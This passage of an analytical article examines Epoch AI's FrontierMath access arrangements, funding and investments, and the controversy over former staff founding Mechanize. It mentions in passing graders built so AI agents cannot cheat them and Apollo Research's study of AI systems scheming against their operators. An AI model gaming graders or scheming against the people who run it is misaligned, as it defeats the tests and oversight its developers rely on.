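| FrontierMath: Open Problems, pilot in January 2026 | 50 public, unsolved problems by July 2026 | Epoch | Anyone can buy the checking programs | Schmidt Sciences, plus sales of access |
| FrontierMath Erdős, September 2026 | 68 public problems, unsolved in August 2026 | Epoch, with open-source code | The same for everyone | No funder named in the announcement |

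OpenAI's continuing access to Tiers 1 to 4 does not break the promises, which applied only to later benchmarks. Open Problems is the better test of those promises. It consists of problems that mathematicians have tried and failed to solve, each with a program (a verifier) that checks proposed solutions. In the launch post, *FrontierMath*, Epoch AI committed to granting access to the verifiers "uniformly, and not exclusively to any entity". OpenAI was the only buyer in July 2026, according to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, and still was in late November.

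The benchmark's problems are public, and rivals can work on them without a verifier, though access that everyone can buy and one company has bought may look much like the old arrangement. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* web page provisionally credits AI with solving one of the problems in August, after a report from an Anthropic researcher whose team had worked with the company's model Claude. Epoch has kept its word on ownership and access. It has also disclosed the grant from Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, and OpenAI's purchase. It is harder for outsiders to check whether Epoch told every contributing mathematician beforehand.

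All these promises concern fairness and honesty, and they do little about the acceleration of AI progress. A verifier can check many attempts automatically, which gives a developer the kind of feedback that worried critics of FrontierMath. If more companies bought access, the arrangement would be fairer but would probably also help AI development more.

FrontierMath Erdős, a set of problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, avoids the question of access because the problems and the code are public. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports Epoch AI's tests of five models, including a then-unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Astra solved two of the 68 problems and the others solved none. Sevilla had worried in 2025 that confidentiality agreements might stop Epoch from sharing what it learned from unreleased models, but in this case Epoch published the scores, the costs and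 the results of extra attempts. Epoch did not state in the announcement the terms of its early access or who paid for more than $220,000 of compute, though Coefficient Giving had made a $600,000 grant for compute in July.

Epoch's work for Google DeepMind in 2026 shows that a company can get a credible score without owning the test, so OpenAI did not need the FrontierMath solutions if all it wanted was an outside test. Epoch ran Tier 4 of the benchmark on DeepMind's "AI co-mathematician", a system of AI agents that work together on mathematics. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) reports that Epoch's staff entered the problems and collected the answers, and that the developers never saw them. The system solved 23 of 48 problems, or 48%, compared with 19% for the Gemini model it is built on. It ran without Epoch's usual limit on how much text a model can generate, so its score is only roughly comparable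 with those of other models.

### Paid work and investments

Epoch AI gets most of its funding from grants and donations, but it also lists work with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic, and with the investment firms Bridgewater and Sequoia. Its 2026 entries for OpenAI are the audit of FrontierMath and a verifier for Open Problems. Epoch gives amounts for most large donations but not for these contracts, so outsiders can't tell how much money it would lose if OpenAI stopped buying its work.

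Epoch might report more favorable results for its clients. Before accepting a partner, it now asks whether it will have full editorial independence over anything publishable. That question was not on the list in the June 2025 essay. The Gemini evaluation is some evidence that this works. Google commissioned it, and Epoch reported record scores but also incorrect citations, a wrong answer to a grade-school problem and failures on two older olympiad problems. Editorial independence does not stop a client from influencing which questions Epoch studies, and it doesn't cover private reports.

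Another concern is that donors who want to inform the public might end up paying for research that mainly serves an AI company. Epoch therefore aims to charge at least as much as industry consultants do, and spends any profit on its mission, mainly on public research. This addresses the risk of subsidizing companies, but higher fees also give Epoch more to lose by annoying a client.

Epoch also commits to disclosing research sponsorship and data-access agreements with industry, though it may leave engagements under $30,000 off its list. Readers who know that OpenAI paid for a benchmark can treat OpenAI's scores with more caution, but only if they learn of the funding in time. With FrontierMath, they learned of it on the day OpenAI announced its record score. Epoch describes its conditions as questions it asks itself, and it allows exceptions to at least one of them, the preference for public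 results.

Finally, Epoch invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that any gains would increase what it can do "in scenarios when our work matters most". The investment is a kind of hedge, because the shares will probably rise if AI advances quickly, giving Epoch more money when people most need to understand AI. If AI stalls, Epoch will lose money but will also have less work to do.

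The investments also give Epoch a financial interest in the success of the industry it forecasts, although it is officially neutral on whether AI should advance. Diversification reduces Epoch's exposure to any one company, but not to the sector as a whole. The interest may be trivial, since an ordinary index fund also holds Nvidia and Google. In explaining the investments, Epoch does not give their size or mention any rule against trading ahead of its own reports. Readers would need to know both to judge how serious the conflict is.

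## Responses to the founding of Mechanize in April 2025

Epoch's primary-purpose rule covers the projects it takes on but can't bind people who leave. In April 2025 Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett announced Mechanize, a start-up that would build simulated workplaces, tests and training data for "the full automation of the economy". Besiroglu had been Epoch's associate director since its launch, and Erdil and Barnett had been researchers there. The founders expected automation to bring explosive growth and abundance, and wanted it as soon as possible. *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) reports that they measured their market by the world's wages, about $60 trillion a year.

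Accounts differ on how many people left Epoch AI. Dyos names three, the same number named in the forum post that spread the news among effective altruists. Sevilla's count was four. He wrote in June that Besiroglu "and three other employees" had left to create the company. He did not name the other three, and no known source resolves the difference. He may have counted someone who joined Mechanize without being a founder.

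Mechanize began with software engineering because a program can check much of the work. Each of its tasks consists of written instructions, a working codebase and a grader that checks whether an AI agent has done the job, according to The Next Web's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026). A developer can use the task to test a model or to train it by reinforcement learning, which means having the model attempt the task many times and adjusting the model so that successful attempts become more likely. An engineer spends about a week on each task, mostly making the grader fair and hard to cheat. Designing a good benchmark takes much the same skill, and Epoch had piloted benchmarks for software engineering and remote work.

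By August 2026 Mechanize had about 35 staff, and Google was negotiating a deal worth more than $1.5 billion to hire some of them and license the company's technology. Google then hired Besiroglu and more than ten Mechanize engineers, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026). In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) introduces Erdil as a researcher at Google DeepMind.

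### How Epoch and Sevilla responded

Epoch first responded through its X account, which reposted the announcement and wished the departing founders luck. Some effective altruists read this as a tacit endorsement. Reposting the announcement publicized the company, though wishing former colleagues well does not necessarily mean endorsing it. Epoch had no immediate comment for Dyos's article. By then Barnett had already left, while Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay at Epoch for "another month or so".

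Sevilla described his personal beliefs in a thread on X. His median estimate was that AI would automate nearly all of society by 2045, and he expected very significant benefits by 2030. He put the chance that AI ends up net bad for humans at 15%. He was not very worried about a violent AI takeover, and was more concerned about concentration of power and gradual disempowerment, a slow loss of human influence as AI takes over economic and political roles. He thought nobody was likely to align AI robustly. He still opposed export controls and treating AI as a military technology, because he thought AI would go better if society adopted it gradually than if a small group controlled it. On balance, he supported faster development so that people could benefit earlier.

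Gradual adoption and faster development partly conflict, because society has less time to adjust when each new model comes sooner. They are compatible if models arrive early and then spread slowly and widely, but people who want faster AI can't be sure that will happen. In 2024, Sevilla was still undecided about the pace of AI.

His remarks about his family caused more anger. He wrote that he "selfishly" cared about himself, his friends and his family benefiting from AI, and that for some older relatives it might matter a great deal whether explosive growth came in 10 years or in 20. He said he would not endanger the current generation for a small reduction in long-term risk, but added that he should not be the one to make such a decision unilaterally.

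Sevilla also considered a hypothetical delay of 100 years. He would refuse it if it cut the risk that AI is ultimately bad for the world from 15% to 1%, because everyone he knew would probably be dead by the end. He would seriously consider it if it cut the risk by a factor of 100, which would take 15% down to 0.15%. The two offers differ by only 0.85 percentage points, which can hardly justify different answers, so he probably did not mean the numbers exactly. He also said that he did not think the world faced this choice. Still, the first offer, which he would refuse, would be very attractive to someone who gave future generations the same weight as people alive today.

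When a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum mistook him for one of the departing staff, Sevilla replied that he would stay on as director and serve Epoch's "public benefit mission". Because this comment concerned his job, it is closer to an official response than the thread was. He said he had passed up chances to join major AI labs because he believed his work at Epoch did more good. He argued that wanting faster AI for the sake of people close to him was different from working at Epoch for selfish reasons. He also said that his views were not those of his employees or of the organisation, which held a "plurality of views".

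Epoch gave its fuller official response in the June 2025 essay, under the heading "We are not a company incubator". It mentioned Mechanize alongside Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation that another co-founder, Marius Hobbhahn, had left Epoch to create. Apollo studies, among other things, whether AI systems scheme against the people who run them. Sevilla wrote that Epoch did not exist to produce such ventures, but that staff would naturally sometimes grow in other directions. He added that Epoch was glad to employ people with different beliefs as long as their work fitted its mission, and would part ways with them when it no longer did.

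The comparison is good evidence that Epoch did not hire for a single view of AI. But it is not a reply to objections to Mechanize's work, because a new safety organisation doesn't undo the effect of a company that speeds up AI.

According to the end of the passage, if staff want to earn money from work they did at Epoch, Epoch "might negotiate deals with them at a fair price". This would stop a founder from taking a nonprofit's work for free, but it also means that Epoch could sell a benchmark to a company whose purpose is to automate work. There is no known evidence of such a deal with Mechanize. Epoch does not list Mechanize as a partner, although it may omit small engagements, and a sale of old work might not count as a partnership. Barnett said that Mechanize did not plan on "meaningfully making use" of benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. A critic replied that "meaningfully"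 left a lot of room.

### What the founders and Epoch owed to donors

Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, called Besiroglu "a traitor" on X. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum defended the charge, arguing that donors worried about AI had paid people to study trends in its capabilities, and that those people had allegedly used the results to start a company that would accelerate it. The commenter first wrote that the donors wanted to slow AI down, then corrected this to say that they wanted to understand trends well enough to make AI safer.

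Barnett denied that anyone had redirected charitable money. He wrote that Mechanize was a new company with its own investors, and that employees do not owe permanent loyalty to the views of their employer's past funders. Another commenter pointed out that Barnett had been arguing publicly against slowing AI for at least two and a half years, and so had never joined the cause he was accused of betraying.

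The permanent obligation that Barnett rejected is easy to argue against. One participant suggested a weaker rule, under which someone who has accepted substantial support should wait for a limited time before working for the other side. This idea is familiar in other professions. But the participant would probably have said that Barnett had not broken even this rule, and it is unclear who "the other side" would be for a funder that wanted good forecasts. The public evidence that the founders misused money is weak. It is much more plausible that the donors unintentionally paid for some of the skill and reputation that made Mechanize possible.

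How much that matters depends on what Mechanize achieves. One commenter thought the alarm odd, because people start ambitious AI companies all the time and most fail. An investor in Mechanize argued that economically useful AI was less worrying than the "geniuses in a data center" that the leading labs were trying to build. Both replies look weaker now that Google has discussed paying more than $1.5 billion for Mechanize's people and technology to help evaluate and develop its own models. A training task that makes a model better at programming can also make it better at AI research, which consists largely of programming. However, The Next Web attributes Google's interest to its weakness in coding compared with OpenAI and Anthropic. If the new staff mainly help Google catch up, they will add to the competition without necessarily making the best models arrive sooner.

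A forum commenter raised a different complaint, about Epoch itself. In February 2023 Epoch had sought funding to last until September 2025, so a donor could have given money when its leaders were more worried about AI, and they could have spent it after becoming less worried. The commenter argued that if the donor would not have given so far ahead knowing this, Epoch might have a duty to offer to return the unspent money. The commenter granted that the change in views was modest and that donors had arguably received the forecasts and data they paid for. Another commenter asked how explicit a promise would have to be to create such a duty.

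Sevilla replied that he had helped to start Epoch to get more evidence on AI and its risks, and had become more sceptical of the risks as he learned more. He wrote that he had tried to be open about this, but he had changed his mind often and explaining every change took time. Nobody in the discussion pointed to a specific promise that Epoch had broken. Some of the misunderstanding also came from outsiders such as Dyos, who called Epoch a "governance institution" and an "industry watchdog", though it had never been either. But Epoch had raised money and recruited on the effective altruism forum, where many readers would assume that an organisation studying AI shared their concerns, and it apparently did little there to correct them.

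A critic on LessWrong said the founding of Mechanize was "quite likely" to make it harder for Epoch to raise money. The donation record of Epoch's largest donor, Coefficient Giving, can be used to partly check this prediction.

| Date | Grant to Epoch | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $1.96 million | General support |
| February 2023 | $0.19 million | General support |
| April 2023 | $6.92 million | General support |
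| April 2024 | $4.13 million | General support |
| March 2025 | $0.07 million | Improvements to FrontierMath |
| April 2025 | $8.50 million | General support |
| March 2026 | $2.74 million | Public tracker of data centres |
| July 2026 | $0.60 million | Compute |
| October 2026 | $22.73 million | General support |

The $8.5 million grant from the month of the launch is weak evidence of how Coefficient Giving reacted. The funder had made a large grant to Epoch each April since 2023, and it may well have decided on this one before the founders announced anything. The 2026 grants are better evidence. They total about $26 million, more than all the earlier grants combined, and Coefficient Giving made them long after it could have read Sevilla's thread and the June essay.

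The prediction was therefore wrong about Coefficient Giving. The funder may not have approved of Mechanize or of Sevilla's opinions, since it could dislike both and still want the data. Epoch AI lists the amounts but not the funder's reasons. Smaller donors may have reacted differently. Two individuals gave Epoch $1 million between them for general support in January 2025, and Epoch lists no individual gift of that kind since, though these may have been one-off donations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work on humanity's long-term prospects, gave Epoch $646,000 in two grants in 2026.

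### Whether forecasters may profit from what they learn

The same LessWrong critic thought the greatest damage was to trust. Forecasting organisations need staff who disagree with each other, because a team with one view of AI tends to share the same biases. They also need outsiders to talk to them freely. In the critic's view, both are possible only if staff who are less worried about AI don't use what they learn to "cash in on the AI boom", so organisations should be more careful about whom they hire.

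An Epoch employee replied that this was a recipe for "an intellectual bubble". The employee wrote that people will always use what they learn for the purposes they think best, and that it would be bad for the AI safety community to rely only on forecasts by committed safety advocates. The critic answered that people should listen to the best forecasters whatever their views, but that the question was whom a safety funder should pay. But if funders pay only forecasters who share their fears, there will be fewer good forecasts from anyone else.

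Other commenters discussed whether forecasters should have a professional code, as doctors and lawyers do. Doctors must keep particular facts about their patients private, but the critic seemed to want a much broader rule, that people should not use what they learn against the interests of those who helped them. One commenter asked whether that rule would also bind people who had left OpenAI over safety and then criticised it. When pressed to say what the founders of Mechanize had misused, the critic answered that they were "recklessly accelerating AI". The argument was then no longer about trust, because the critic named no confidential fact that the founders had exploited, and someone who thinks faster AI is good would see no misuse.

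Another commenter thought Epoch had been right to hire the three but wrong to take on projects such as tests of how well AI can operate a computer, and to give Besiroglu so much influence over Epoch's work. But Besiroglu had been associate director from the start, so Epoch had no later promotion to refuse him.

Two people with a new company stayed on at Epoch for some weeks, where they could presumably still see unpublished work and talk to its partners. An ordinary conflict-of-interest policy would limit that access regardless of anyone's views on faster AI, and this narrower rule would have been easier to apply. Sevilla did not explain in June how Epoch had handled the overlap.

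### Whether Sevilla can lead a neutral organisation

Sevilla's support for faster AI led some critics to doubt that Epoch could be neutral under him. One forum commenter compared his role to that of a politician, who may love their own mother but should not give her interests extra weight when voting on a bill. Another replied that Epoch cannot speed up AI for Sevilla's relatives alone, so anything that helped them would help everyone now alive. The first commenter answered that people differ in how much they gain. Someone over 50 may not live to benefit from AI that arrives late, so they have more reason to accept a risk that a child's parents would refuse. This point is fair, and it would apply equally to a director who wanted to slow AI down for the sake of young children.

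LessWrong users who read the same remarks disagreed about whether reducing existential risk motivates Sevilla at all. One thought that it sincerely did, along with other things, and that he differed from safety advocates mainly on empirical questions, such as which risks are most likely. Another thought he had plainly rejected the concern, because he would not delay AI's benefits for a small reduction in existential risk. A third objected that someone can refuse to trade a lot of one good for a little of another and still care about the second.

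Part of this dispute is about definitions. Humanity permanently losing control of its future through gradual disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe even without a violent takeover, and Sevilla says he worries about it. But one of his defenders overstated his view by claiming that he puts existential risk at 15% or more. Sevilla gave 15% as the chance that AI turns out net bad for humans, which includes outcomes much milder than extinction, so his estimate of existential risk can't be higher than 15% and is probably lower.

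The most convincing reading came from a commenter who thought that Sevilla has no detailed plan for reducing risk. On this reading, he publishes research because he thinks AI matters a great deal and people generally do better when they are well informed, much as someone might give cash to very poor people without a theory of how they will spend it. This fits his June essay, in which he does not mention existential risk. The reading also implies that safety-minded donors who support Epoch are relying on the effects of its work and shouldn't assume that its director shares their aims.

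Sevilla answered doubts about Epoch's neutrality by pointing to the forecasters who use its data and disagree with him. Epoch's work on chip smuggling is further evidence that his opinions don't slant the data, since it could help officials enforce the export controls he opposes. A director's opinions can more easily affect which projects an organisation chooses, and the primary-purpose rule does little to prevent this. For example, two benchmarks may inform the public equally well while one is far more useful to developers, and a director who welcomes faster AI has less reason to choose the one that helps developers less.
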